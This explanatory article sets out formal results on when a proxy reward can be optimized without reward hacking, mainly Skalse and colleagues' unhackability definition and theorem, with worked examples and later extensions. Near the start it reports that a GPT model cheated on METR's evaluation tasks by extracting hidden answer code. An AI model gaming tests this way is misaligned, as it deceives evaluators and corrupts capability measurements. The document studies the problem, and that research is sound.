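# When can a proxy reward be safe to optimize? Formal results on unhackable proxies

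## Proxy rewards, policies and the definition of unhackability

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that the scores go up. The rule that assigns the scores is the reward function. The true reward is the reward function that would express exactly what the designers want. Designers can rarely write it down in full, so they train on a proxy reward instead, such as points in a game, the number of tests that a piece of code passes, or the output of a second model trained to predict human ratings. A system that becomes very good at collecting the proxy reward can become worse as measured by the true reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call this failure reward hacking, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law.

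Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimize a proxy. Many researchers had collected examples of the failure by then, but nobody had defined it formally. Their definition, in its informal version, is that a proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. (The paper appeared in the proceedings of the NeurIPS conference under a slightly different title, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.)

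METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports a recent case in which the measure was a test score rather than a training reward. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly cheated on METR's software tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. Sol's was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure robust.

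### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

Nearly all the formal results use the Markov decision process, or MDP, to model a system that acts over time. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A and a reward function R. A transition function T gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution I gives the probability of each starting state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues assume that S and A are finite and that the agent can reach every state. They hold the environment fixed and vary only the reward, so that they can compare the true reward with a proxy in the same environment.

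A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, and stochastic otherwise. Following a policy produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return J(π) is the expected discounted sum of those rewards, in which the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. A reward function thus orders all policies from lowest return to highest, and this order is what matters for reward hacking.

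Return has a second description, on which most of the later proofs rest. Take a policy π and write F(s, a) for the discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s:

F(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the state at time t is s and the action is a)

A policy's occupancy measure is the list of these numbers for all state-action pairs. Skalse and colleagues call it discounted visit counts. For every policy, the numbers add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1. Some authors multiply them by (1 − γ) so that they sum to 1, and call the result the normalized occupancy measure.

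Now compute the return. The expected reward at time t is the sum, over all pairs (s, a), of the probability of that pair at time t multiplied by R(s, a). The return adds these up over time with the weights γᵗ. Since R(s, a) does not depend on t, one can do the sum over time first, and that sum is exactly F(s, a). What remains is

J(π) = Σ F(s, a) · R(s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a).

The return is a dot product of two lists of numbers, one describing what the policy does and the other containing the rewards. Geometrically, each policy is a point in a space with one coordinate per state-action pair, a reward function is a direction in that space, and the return measures how far the point lies along that direction. Reward hacking happens when a step from one policy's point to another's goes forward along the proxy's direction but backward along the true reward's.

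The same paper illustrates the counting with a small environment. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1. From either state, action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 leads to state 1. The agent starts in each state with probability 1/2, and γ is 0.5, so every occupancy measure sums to 2. Let the rewards in state 0 be 0 for action 0 and 3 for action 1, and the rewards in state 1 be 2 for action 0 and 1 for action 1.

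Under the policy that always takes action 0, the agent starts in state 1 in half of the runs, acts there once and never returns, so F(1, 0) = 0.5. The rest of the total is F(0, 0) = 1.5. The return is 1.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The policy that always takes action 1 has F(0, 1) = 0.5 and F(1, 1) = 1.5, and its return is 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 1 = 3.

Return is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the action probabilities. Suppose the agent tosses a coin once, before it starts, and then sticks to one of these two policies. Its occupancy measure is the average of the two, and so is its return, which is 2. Suppose instead that it tosses a new coin at every step, so that its action probabilities are halfway between those of the two policies. Then all four state-action pairs have an occupancy of 0.5, and the return is 0.5 × (0 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 3, which is not the average. The ordinary policy with the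 averaged occupancy measure stays in its current state with probability 3/4, and its return is 2.

Because return is a dot product, multiplying a reward function by a positive number multiplies every return by that number, and adding a constant b to every reward adds b/(1 − γ) to every return. Neither operation changes the order of any two policies. A proxy can therefore have quite different values from the true reward and still rank all policies identically.

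### Three answers

A single choice is enough to illustrate much of the theory. A system must give one of three answers, A, B or C, and then stops. The table below lists the rewards, and its last column gives the base policy, where optimization starts.

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward | Probability under the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 1/3 |

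A could be a useless answer, B a good one, and C one that impresses the grader more than it helps the user. There is one state and one step, so the occupancy measure is the list of the probabilities of A, B and C. If a policy picks B with probability p and C with probability q, its proxy return is 0.9p + q and its true return is p + 0.2q.

The base policy has a proxy return of about 0.63 and a true return of 0.4. A policy that always answers B has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1, while one that always answers C has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 0.2. Switching from "always B" to "always C" therefore raises the proxy return by 0.1 but lowers the true return by 0.8. This reversal alone makes the proxy hackable. It can happen even with a reasonable proxy. This one correctly scores A as the worst answer and gives B nearly the correct score, and moving from the base policy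 to "always B" improves both returns. But a system that starts from the base policy and maximizes the proxy ends up always answering C, which halves its true return from 0.4 to 0.2.

### Hackable pairs, equivalence and simplification

Skalse and colleagues state the definition for two reward functions R₁ and R₂, with returns J₁ and J₂, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π. The pair is hackable if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

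J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the pair is hackable if Π contains two policies where the first has strictly higher value than the second under R₁ and strictly lower value under R₂. If Π contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable. This definition allows ties, so under an unhackable proxy two policies may have equal value when their true values differ, or different values when their true values are equal.

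A pair of rewards can be unhackable in two uninteresting ways. The rewards may be equivalent on Π, meaning they rank all the policies in Π in the same order. Or one of them may be trivial on Π, meaning it gives every policy in Π the same return, so there is no strict ranking to contradict. A designer would get equivalence by writing down the true reward exactly, up to differences that affect no ranking. A trivial proxy is safe, but it gives training no basis for preferring one policy to another. Skalse and colleagues asked whether a pair can be unhackable when the rewards are not equivalent and neither is trivial.

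A reward function can be trivial even when its individual rewards differ. In the two-state environment above, suppose the rewards are −0.5 for staying in state 0, −1.5 for leaving it, 1.5 for leaving state 1 and 0.5 for staying there. Always taking action 0 earns 1.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0, and always taking action 1 earns 0.5 × (−1.5) + 1.5 × 0.5 = 0. Every other policy also earns 0, because whatever the agent gains from a move, it loses in later discounted rewards. Reinforcement learning researchers call this construction potential shaping. Adding such a term to a reward function changes many of the individual rewards without changing any policy's return.

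Whether two rewards form a hackable pair depends on the policy set Π as well as on the rewards. In the three-answer example, the true reward is (0, 1, 0.2) for A, B and C. Over the three deterministic policies, it is equivalent to the reward (0, 10, 5), since both rank B first, C second and A last. The pair becomes hackable if the system can also randomize. A policy that answers B with probability 0.4 and A otherwise has a return of 0.4 under the true reward, which is higher than the 0.2 of "always C". Under (0, 10, 5), its return is 4, which is below the 5 of "always C".

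Between equivalence and triviality lies the idea that a proxy might be a coarser version of the true reward. This is what people usually have in mind when they hope that a rough specification will do. Skalse and colleagues call R₂ a simplification of R₁ on Π if three conditions hold:

- for all π and π′ in Π, if J₁(π) < J₁(π′) then J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′);
- for all π and π′ in Π, if J₁(π) = J₁(π′) then J₂(π) = J₂(π′);
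- for at least one pair in Π, J₂(π) = J₂(π′) although J₁(π) ≠ J₁(π′).

A simplification turns some strict preferences into ties and otherwise leaves the ranking unchanged. It may not break ties, so simplification is a stricter condition than unhackability. On the three deterministic policies of the example, the reward (0, 1, 1) is a simplification of the true reward because it keeps A at the bottom and ties B with C, which the true reward ranks differently. The reward (0, 1, 0) is also a simplification because it keeps B on top and ties A with C.

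### Symmetric, but not transitive

The definition of a hackable pair, unlike that of simplification, is symmetric in R₁ and R₂. Swapping π and π′ swaps the two inequalities, so if the true reward is hackable with respect to the proxy, then the proxy is hackable with respect to the true reward. This is odd, because the worry is only that optimizing the proxy will reduce the true reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that the symmetry remains even if we consider only sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises. This restriction gives back the original definition, because π followed by π′ is already such a sequence.

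Unhackability is not transitive. R₁ and R₃ can be hackable with respect to each other even if R₁ and R₂ are an unhackable pair and so are R₂ and R₃. A trivial reward is unhackable with respect to every reward function, so if unhackability were transitive, no two reward functions could form a hackable pair. Transitivity also fails when R₂ is nontrivial. On the three deterministic answers, the reward (0, 1, 1) is unhackable with respect to the proxy (0, 0.9, 1), because both put A last and (0, 1, 1) leaves B and C tied. It is unhackable with respect to the true reward for the same reason. But the proxy and the true reward are hackable with respect to each other, because they rank B and C in opposite orders.

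A designer therefore cannot certify a proxy by checking it against an intermediate specification that someone else has checked against the true reward, unless the checks establish more than unhackability. Two rewards are, however, unhackable with respect to each other if both are simplifications of the same third reward. If the first ranks π strictly above π′, the third must too, so the second either ranks π above π′ or ranks them equally. Sharing a simplification does not give the same guarantee. In the example, (0, 1, 1) is a simplification of both the proxy and the true reward, yet the pair is hackable.

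### No assumption about the optimizer

Skalse and colleagues use "optimizing" to mean running a search, such as stochastic gradient descent, that produces one candidate policy after another and tends to move toward higher proxy return. The search need not find the best policy. Under their definition, a proxy is unhackable if the set contains no two policies such that going from one to the other would raise the proxy return and lower the true return. This condition does not depend on where the search begins, how large its steps are or whether it ever reaches a maximum.

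They call this assumption conservative, arguing that optimization in deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and that its results vary a great deal from run to run. Training often stops well short of the best policy, and then a better-tuned algorithm suddenly finds a different one. They give the example of Half-Cheetah, a standard benchmark with a simulated running robot, where one group's improved tuning produced a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. A guarantee that held only for the routes earlier optimizers had taken would not have covered that gait.

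The same uncertainty explains why the definition covers the whole ranking of policies, not just the top. Getting the top right is easy, because any policy is optimal under a reward that gives 0 to each action the policy might take and −1 to every other action. In the three-answer example, doing this for "always B" gives the proxy (−1, 0, −1), whose best policy is also the best under the true reward. But the proxy still misranks some policies below the top. A policy that answers B one time in ten and A otherwise has a proxy return of −0.9, better than the −1 of "always C", but a true return of 0.1, worse than the 0.2 of "always C". Optimizing this proxy to its maximum would do no harm, but stopping halfway might.

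Because the definition makes so few assumptions, it is arguably too strict, as its authors acknowledge. One reason is that it treats the proxy and the true reward symmetrically, so a pair counts as hackable even when the only policies that reverse the ranking are elaborate ones with a low proxy return and a high true return. A system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing proxy would rank solving climate change below cleaning a plate. Simple policies with a low proxy return and a high true return matter more, because they can appear early in training, while the true reward still looks good, and lead the designers to trust a proxy that later steers the system away from those policies.

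Skalse and colleagues sketch two ways to loosen the definition. One is to count a reversal as hacking only if the loss of true return exceeds some tolerance ε. In the three-answer example, the proxy would still be hackable for any ε below 0.8, the loss in going from B to C. The other is to measure how many pairs of policies the proxy misorders. It misorders one of the three pairs of deterministic answers, but whether that is a lot depends on how likely the optimizer is to compare B with C, which again requires an assumption about the optimizer's route. Later definitions compare each new policy with a base policy instead of comparing all pairs. Under the strict definition, an unhackable proxy guarantees that no hacking will occur, but optimizing a hackable one may not lead to hacking.

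The definition can also cover reward tampering, which some authors separate from reward hacking. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the machinery that produces its rewards, such as a sensor or a memory register. If the state description includes the sensor's condition, tampering is another policy with a high proxy return and possibly a low true one, and the same two inequalities apply.

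### The cleaning robot

The main example in Skalse and colleagues' paper is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, written as a list of zeros and ones in that order, so there are eight policies, all deterministic. Each room has a non-negative reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms the robot cleans. With rewards [1, 2, 3], cleaning the attic and the kitchen gives a return of 1 + 3 = 4. The return is again a dot product, with the list of cleaned rooms taking the place of the occupancy measure.

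Suppose that the owner values all rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but mentions only the attic and the bedroom. The proxy is [1, 1, 0]. Sorting the eight policies by proxy return gives this:

| Proxy return | Rooms cleaned | True returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; kitchen | 0; 1 |
| 1 | attic; bedroom; attic and kitchen; bedroom and kitchen | 1; 1; 2; 2 |
| 2 | attic and bedroom; all three | 2; 3 |

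The lowest true return in each row equals the highest in the row above, so moving to a higher proxy return never lowers the true return, and the pair is unhackable. However, the proxy is not a simplification, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the kitchen, while the true reward ranks them equally.

Any increase in the kitchen's worth would make the pair hackable. If it were worth 1.01 instead of 1, cleaning the kitchen alone would earn more true reward than cleaning the attic alone, but less proxy reward.

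Leaving a second room out of the proxy has the same effect, with no change in the true reward. Under the proxy [1, 0, 0], cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. A robot that switches from the two rooms to the attic therefore increases its proxy return but leaves the house dirtier.

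Another natural shortcut is to reward every room equally. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2] and the proxy is [1, 1, 1], so that the robot simply counts clean rooms. One clean room has a true return between 1 and 2, two have between 2.5 and 3.5, and all three have 4.5. Cleaning more rooms therefore always gives a higher true return, and the pair is unhackable. The proxy is also a simplification in the exact sense, because it makes some of the eight policies tie, while none tie under the true reward. If the kitchen's value rises to 3, the true reward becomes [1, 1.5, 3] and the pair is hackable. The attic and the bedroom together are then worth 2.5, less than the kitchen alone, but cleaning them has a higher proxy return. With the other two values fixed, the pair becomes hackable when the kitchen's value exceeds their sum, 2.5.

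From these cases Skalse and colleagues draw a rule of thumb: overlooking details is acceptable so long as the overlooked details together matter less than any one of the details that the proxy keeps. They are careful not to offer it as more than an intuition. The exact rule for a house with any finite number of rooms runs as follows. The proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair exactly when one can pick two sets of rooms, S₁ and S₂, so that

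- the proxy rewards of the rooms in S₁ add up to less than those of the rooms in S₂, and
- the true rewards of the rooms in S₁ add up to more than those of the rooms in S₂.

The proof takes two lines. Each policy is a set of rooms and its return is the sum over that set, so the rule is just the general definition applied to this house. The rule is useful because it shows how much there is to check. Rooms that belong to both sets cancel from both comparisons, so only pairs of sets with no room in common need checking. There are 13 such pairs for three rooms and about 1.7 billion for twenty. Skalse and colleagues found no obvious shortcut that would turn the rule into simple advice about what a designer may safely omit.

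Simplification is even harder to arrange at will, because some ties between policies force others. Suppose the owner decides that the attic does not matter provided that the bedroom and the kitchen are clean. This sets the return of [0, 1, 1] equal to that of [1, 1, 1], and since return is a sum over rooms, the attic's reward must be 0. The attic then does not matter when the other rooms are dirty either, although the owner never specified that. Skalse and colleagues picture the eight policies as the corners of a cube, which this simplification flattens into a square. If two corners that differ in a single room merge, so do the other three pairs that differ only in that room. Corners that differ in more than one room can merge without any other pair merging. For example, with the rewards [1, 1.5, 2.5], cleaning only the attic and the bedroom gives the same return as cleaning only the kitchen,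 and no other two policies tie.

Both proxies in this house are unhackable only because the robot never acts at random. A robot that tosses a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails, has an expected return of 0.5 under the proxy [1, 1, 0], which is more than the 0 for cleaning the kitchen. Under the true reward [1, 1, 1], its expected return is still 0.5, but cleaning the kitchen returns 1. The room-counting proxy fails in a similar way for the true reward [1, 1.5, 2]. A robot that cleans both the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6, and otherwise nothing, cleans 1.2 rooms on average, so the proxy ranks this above cleaning only the kitchen. But its expected true return is 1.5, while cleaning the kitchen returns 2. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every stochastic policy is available, any non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial true reward is hackable unless the two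 are equivalent.

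## Why almost no proxy is unhackable when every policy is allowed

The cleaning robot's two good proxies became hackable once the robot could toss a coin. Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in every finite environment. Their theorem is about stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, and it uses the notion of an open set. A set of stationary policies is open if, for every policy in it, the set also contains all stationary policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. The policies that give every action a positive probability in every state form an open set, because a small enough change to such a policy leaves all its probabilities positive. A finite set of policies is not open, because even a tiny change to one of them usually produces a policy outside the set.

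Theorem 1 of the paper applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions in which the agent can reach every state. If the policy set contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it.

The theorem applies to any policy set that contains a non-empty open subset, and it assumes nothing further about how the environment works. The set of all stationary policies contains such a subset, so the only unhackable proxies on it are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that value all policies equally. The theorem also rules out non-trivial simplifications, since a simplification is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

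The paper's abstract states more simply that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards can only be unhackable "if one of them is constant". This leaves out equivalent rewards, such as a true reward and twice that reward, which are unhackable even when neither is constant. "Constant" must also refer to the return, not to the individual rewards.

### Mixing the best policy with the worst

The proof is easiest for non-stationary policies, which can depend on the whole history. An agent with memory can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow one of two policies to the end. If the coin selects π with probability λ and π′ otherwise, the mixture's return is λJ(π) + (1 − λ)J(π′) under any reward function.

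Suppose that R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both. Among the policies that are best under R₁, we pick one with the highest return under R₂. If another policy did better under R₂, unhackability would require it to do at least as well under R₁. It would then also be best under R₁, and we would have picked it instead. The same reasoning gives a policy that is worst under both rewards. Let π_λ be the mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise.

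As λ goes from 0 to 1, the return of π_λ rises steadily from the lowest possible value to the highest under both rewards. So for any policy π, exactly one number α gives π_α the same return as π under R₁, and exactly one number β gives π_β the same return as π under R₂. If α were smaller than β, the mixture π_λ with λ halfway between them would have a higher return than π under R₁ and a lower one under R₂, so the pair of rewards would be hackable. If α were larger than β, both comparisons would flip and the pair would still be hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore have α = β for every policy. Each policy then lies at the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

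This argument explains why, in the three-answer example, the reward (0, 10, 5) becomes a hackable proxy for the true reward (0, 1, 0.2) once the system can randomize. The policy "always C" is 20% of the way from the worst policy to the best under the true reward, and 50% of the way under the proxy. A policy that answers B with a probability between 20% and 50%, and A otherwise, is therefore better than "always C" under the true reward but worse under the proxy. A proxy avoids this reversal only if its reward for C is exactly 20% of the way from its reward for A to its reward for B.

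Rounding off the true reward does not make a proxy unhackable either. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent moves left or right along a line or stays where it is. The true reward is a bell curve over the positions, and the proxy is a step function that is high near the peak and low elsewhere. Three neighbouring positions might have true rewards of 10, 4 and 1 and proxy rewards of 1, 1 and 0. An agent at the middle position can stay, or move left or right with equal probability. Moving has a higher expected true reward than staying (5.5 against 4) but a lower expected proxy reward (0.5 against 1).

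Skalse and colleagues point out that this proof does not apply directly to stationary policies, because the mixture is usually not stationary. For the full set of stationary policies, however, there is a way around the difficulty. Every occupancy measure F satisfies one equation for each state s:

Σₐ F(s, a) = I(s) + γ Σ F(s′, a′) · T(s | s′, a′), where the second sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′).

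In words, the discounted visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. When γ is below 1, any non-negative F that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. That policy takes action a in state s with probability F(s, a) divided by the sum of F over all actions in s. The equations are linear, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. Some stationary policy therefore has the same occupancy measure as the mixture, and so the same return. In the two-state environment of the previous section, that policy stays in its current state with probability 3/4.

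### The proof for smaller sets of stationary policies

A smaller policy set may contain neither the best and worst policies nor their mixtures, so Theorem 1 needs another proof. The proof starts from the equations above, which confine all occupancy measures to a flat space. This space has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, because there are |S||A| state-action pairs and |S| independent equations. A stationary policy has the same number of free choices, because |A| − 1 of the probabilities in each state determine the last one. With one state and three answers, the space is a plane, and the policies fill a triangle in it.

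Skalse and colleagues first prove, as a lemma, that the occupancy measures of an open set of policies form an open set in this flat space. The map from policies to occupancy measures is continuous, because a small change in a policy makes a small change in its occupancy measure. The map is also one-to-one on an open set of policies. Every policy there takes every action with positive probability and thus visits every state, so one can recover the policy by the division described above. By invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, a continuous one-to-one map from an open set into a space of the same dimension has an open image.

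Suppose R₁ and R₂ are unhackable and non-trivial on a policy set that contains an open set. Take a point x in the open part of the occupancy measures. The points with the same return as x under R₁ form a hyperplane through x, which is a line if the flat space is a plane. The return is higher on one side of the hyperplane and lower on the other. R₂ has its own hyperplane through x. If the two hyperplanes differ, they divide the space around x into four wedges, and in one of these the return is higher than at x under R₁ but lower under R₂. Since x lies in an open set, some available policy has its occupancy measure in that wedge, which would make the pair hackable. The two hyperplanes must therefore coincide.

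The base policy in the three-answer example has such a wedge beside it. Lowering the probabilities of A and B by 0.01 each and raising that of C by 0.02 increases the proxy return by 0.011 but decreases the true return by 0.006. The proxy return rises because the change in C adds 0.02 and the change in B subtracts only 0.009.

It remains to extend the result from the open part to the whole policy set. Let f and f′ be the occupancy measures of any two policies in the set that have the same return under R₁. Choose a point g in the open part and shrink both towards it:

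x = g + t(f − g) and x′ = g + t(f′ − g).

If t is small enough, both x and x′ lie in the open part. Their difference is t(f − f′), so, like f and f′, they have the same return under R₁, and x′ lies on the R₁ hyperplane through x. This is also the R₂ hyperplane through x, so x and x′ have the same return under R₂, and so do f and f′. The same argument works with the rewards exchanged, so the two rewards tie exactly the same pairs of policies. Because the rewards are unhackable, they cannot rank any other pair in opposite orders, so they are equivalent.

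### How few proxies are equivalent to the true reward

A designer who wants an equivalent proxy may make two kinds of change to the true reward. One is to multiply it by a positive number. The other is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds

γ · (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s)

to the reward in state s. When we add up the discounted rewards, the next state's potential at each step cancels against the subtraction at the step after it. Only the starting state's potential is left, with a minus sign. The return of every policy therefore changes by the same amount. Adding a constant to all rewards is the special case in which all states have the same potential.

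*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives an exact test for whether a term can be added to any reward without harm. The term must make every policy optimal when it is the only reward. This happens when all actions in each reachable state have the same best attainable long-run value. The trivial reward from the two-state environment, which comes from potentials of 1 in state 0 and −1 in state 1, passes the test. Its long-run value is −1 from state 0 and 1 from state 1. In state 0, staying is therefore worth −0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = −1, and leaving is worth −1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = −1.

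For a non-trivial true reward, the unhackable proxies form a set of dimension |S| + 1 in a reward space of dimension |S||A|. Potential shaping accounts for |S| of these dimensions because the potential has one free number per state, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms this count. No other added term is trivial on all policies, because the occupancy measures fill an open part of a space that is only |S| dimensions smaller than the full one. Positive scaling also gives equivalent rewards and adds the remaining dimension.

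With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers, and the nontrivial unhackable proxies form a set with only 11 dimensions. A proxy whose 40 numbers are drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in that set, which is what "almost no proxy" means here. Including trivial proxies doesn't change this, since they form a set with only 10 dimensions.

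The one exception is a single choice between two actions, where the count is 2 out of 2 and a proxy only has to score the better action higher. With a third action, the proxy must also give that action exactly the right score relative to the other two, and the count is 2 out of 3.

Letting the reward depend on the next state as well gives the designer more freedom, but it doesn't make an unhackable proxy easier to find. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a change called S′-redistribution, which raises the reward for one possible next state and lowers it for another so that the expected reward of each action stays the same. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are now 400 reward values to choose, and the equivalent reward functions form a set of 371 dimensions. This is still 29 dimensions short, so the proxy must satisfy 29 exact equations, which a reward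 estimated from data will hardly ever do.

Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward for a narrow task is a proxy for a broader reward that captures everything people value. Over all policies, the two are hackable unless they rank every policy in the same way. This undermines the hope of giving a system a reward for a limited job without first writing down all of those values.

### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

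Skalse and colleagues tried two ways of excluding policies that no competent training algorithm would produce. Their Corollary 2 shows that the theorem still holds under both, so the reversals are not limited to the excluded policies.

The first restriction keeps only policies whose proxy return is within some ε > 0 of the maximum. Mixing a little random exploration into a policy that maximizes the proxy gives every action a positive probability. If the exploration is rare enough, the return stays strictly within ε of the maximum, even after any sufficiently small change to the mixed policy. The near-optimal policies therefore contain an open set, and Theorem 1 applies.

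For the earlier proxy (0, 10, 5) and true reward (0, 1, 0.2), the policy "always B" is best under both. But the proxy is still hackable even if we allow only policies with a proxy return of at least 9.5. One such policy answers B with probability 0.95 and A otherwise, which gives a proxy return of 9.5 and a true return of 0.95. Another answers B with probability 0.91 and C otherwise. Its proxy return is higher, at 9.55, but its true return is only 0.928. Limiting the set does limit the damage, since no reversal within it can lower the true return by more than 0.03, but the theorem doesn't cover the size of a reversal.

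Their other attempt was to keep only policies that in every state take some action with probability at least δ, for some δ < 1. This set also contains an open set. Take a deterministic policy and let it explore at rate e, so that with probability e it picks uniformly at random from all the actions and otherwise takes its usual one. The usual action then has probability 1 − e + e/|A|, which exceeds δ whenever e < 1 − δ. With four actions, δ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the usual action has probability 0.9625 and each of the others has 0.0125. Changing these probabilities by less than 0.0125 keeps them all positive and the usual action's above 0.9.

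The paper's proof instead requires an exploration rate between δ and 1, which looks like a slip. At δ = 0.9, the agent would explore at least 90% of the time, and with four actions it would take its usual action with probability at most 0.325. A small exploration rate fixes the proof, so the corollary still holds.

### A proof from gradients, and wrong world models

The hyperplane proof depends on the return being linear in the occupancy measure. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a proof that doesn't need this linearity and also covers errors in world models. Some AI systems plan with a world model, a learned approximation of how the environment responds to their actions. The predicted transitions can be wrong even when the reward is right. The paper calls two transition models exploitable if one policy has a strictly higher return than another under the first model and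 a strictly lower return under the second. This is the definition of a hackable pair, with transition models in place of rewards.

A small error can cause such a reversal. Suppose an agent starts on a ledge and earns 1 per step until it falls off, then nothing, with γ = 0.9. Action 0 is safe, while action 1 carries a 1% risk of falling at each step. The world model swaps these risks. Always taking action 0 actually returns 10 and always taking action 1 returns about 9.17, but the model predicts the reverse. An agent that plans with the model therefore chooses the risky action, even though each predicted probability is off by only one percentage point.

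The hyperplane proof does not apply here because the same policy has different occupancy measures under the two transition models. The return is still a rational function of the action probabilities, that is, a ratio of two polynomials. In the two-state environment, for example, if action 1 has probability x in state 0 and y in state 1, the discounted number of visits to state 1 is (1 + 2x)/(2 + x − y). In general, the returns from each starting state solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on the policy, so each return is a ratio of determinants.

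Rational functions are smooth, so each return has a gradient at every policy that takes all actions with positive probability. The gradient lists how fast the return changes with each action probability. Write J₁ and J₂ for two returns, whether they differ in the reward or in the transition model, and suppose that neither is constant. At a given policy, there are three possibilities:

- If the gradients lie along different lines, one can solve for a direction in which J₁ rises and J₂ falls at the same rate.
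- If they point in exactly opposite directions, moving along the gradient of J₁ raises J₁ and lowers J₂.
- If they are positively proportional, every small step that raises one return at first order also raises the other.

In either of the first two cases, small steps forwards and backwards along the chosen direction give two policies that J₁ and J₂ rank in opposite orders. In the three-answer example, the gradients of the proxy and true returns with respect to the probabilities of B and C are (0.9, 1) and (1, 0.2). These lie along different lines, and the step described earlier, (−0.01, +0.02), raises one return and lowers the other.

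In the remaining case, the gradients are positively proportional throughout some open set, wherever neither is zero. A rational function that is zero on an open set is zero everywhere it is defined, so the gradients lie along the same line at all policies that take every action with positive probability. The paper also shows that neither gradient vanishes at any of these policies, so the gradients cannot switch from pointing the same way to pointing in opposite directions. Any two of these policies with the same J₁ can be joined by a path along which J₁ stays constant, because the occupancy measures with a given return form a convex set. J₂ is also constant along this path, since its gradient is proportional to that of J₁. So J₂ depends only on J₁, and it rises whenever J₁ rises. By continuity, this extends to policies that never take some actions, and the two returns are equivalent.

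It follows that if a policy set contains an open set, any two non-constant returns either are equivalent on the policy set or rank some pair of its policies in opposite orders. Theorem 1 states this for two rewards in one environment. The result for two transition models with one reward is new. Corollary 2 also carries over to that case, so keeping only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent exploitation. To get a positive result, the paper allows small reversals and derives a planning horizon within which no larger ones occur.

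Any exploitable pair of transition models can be turned into a hackable pair of rewards, but the converse is false. The hackable pair consists of the original reward and a second reward equal to the difference between the occupancy measures of the two misranked policies. The converse fails when, for example, one reward function rewards action 1 and another rewards action 2, regardless of the state. These reward functions rank the policies "always 1" and "always 2" in opposite orders, but no error about transitions can reverse the ranking of those two policies. Like Theorem 1, the results cover only finitely many states and actions.

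### The objection that the definition is too strict

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the definition of unhackability "clearly too restrictive" because only a proxy equivalent to the true reward can satisfy it. They want a definition to separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. For example, maximizing the negative of the true reward lowers the true return, but nobody would call this hacking a proxy. They also want a threshold of true return below which the result counts as hacking, since a mediocre outcome is not necessarily a hacked one. Their own definition uses the base policy's return as the threshold and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour.

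*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. If maximizing the proxy lowers the true return below the base policy's, then the base policy and the proxy-maximizing policy form a reversal, unless the base policy already maximized the proxy. The converse does not hold, because the proxy (0, 10, 5) is hackable under the stricter definition, but maximizing it leads to "always B", the best policy.

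Whether an outcome counts as bad also depends on the threshold. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that theoretical results which compare a system with the best possible one cannot distinguish a disappointing outcome from a harmful one. They call performance detrimental only if it is worse than deploying no system at all. In the three-answer example, maximizing the original proxy gives a true return of 0.2. Laidlaw and colleagues would count that as hacking, because the base policy earns 0.4. But if a user without the system would get nothing, worth 0, the hacked system is still better than none. Knowing only that a pair is hackable, we can't tell whether maximizing the proxy would do worse than the base policy or worse than no system.

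The strict definition also doesn't measure how much true return a reversal can lose. It classes the proxy (0, 1, 0.21) as hackable with respect to the true reward (0, 1, 0.2), and it classes the negative of the true reward the same way. The proxy ranks "always C" above answering B with probability 0.205 and A otherwise, while the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. But no reversal under this proxy can lower true return by as much as 0.01.

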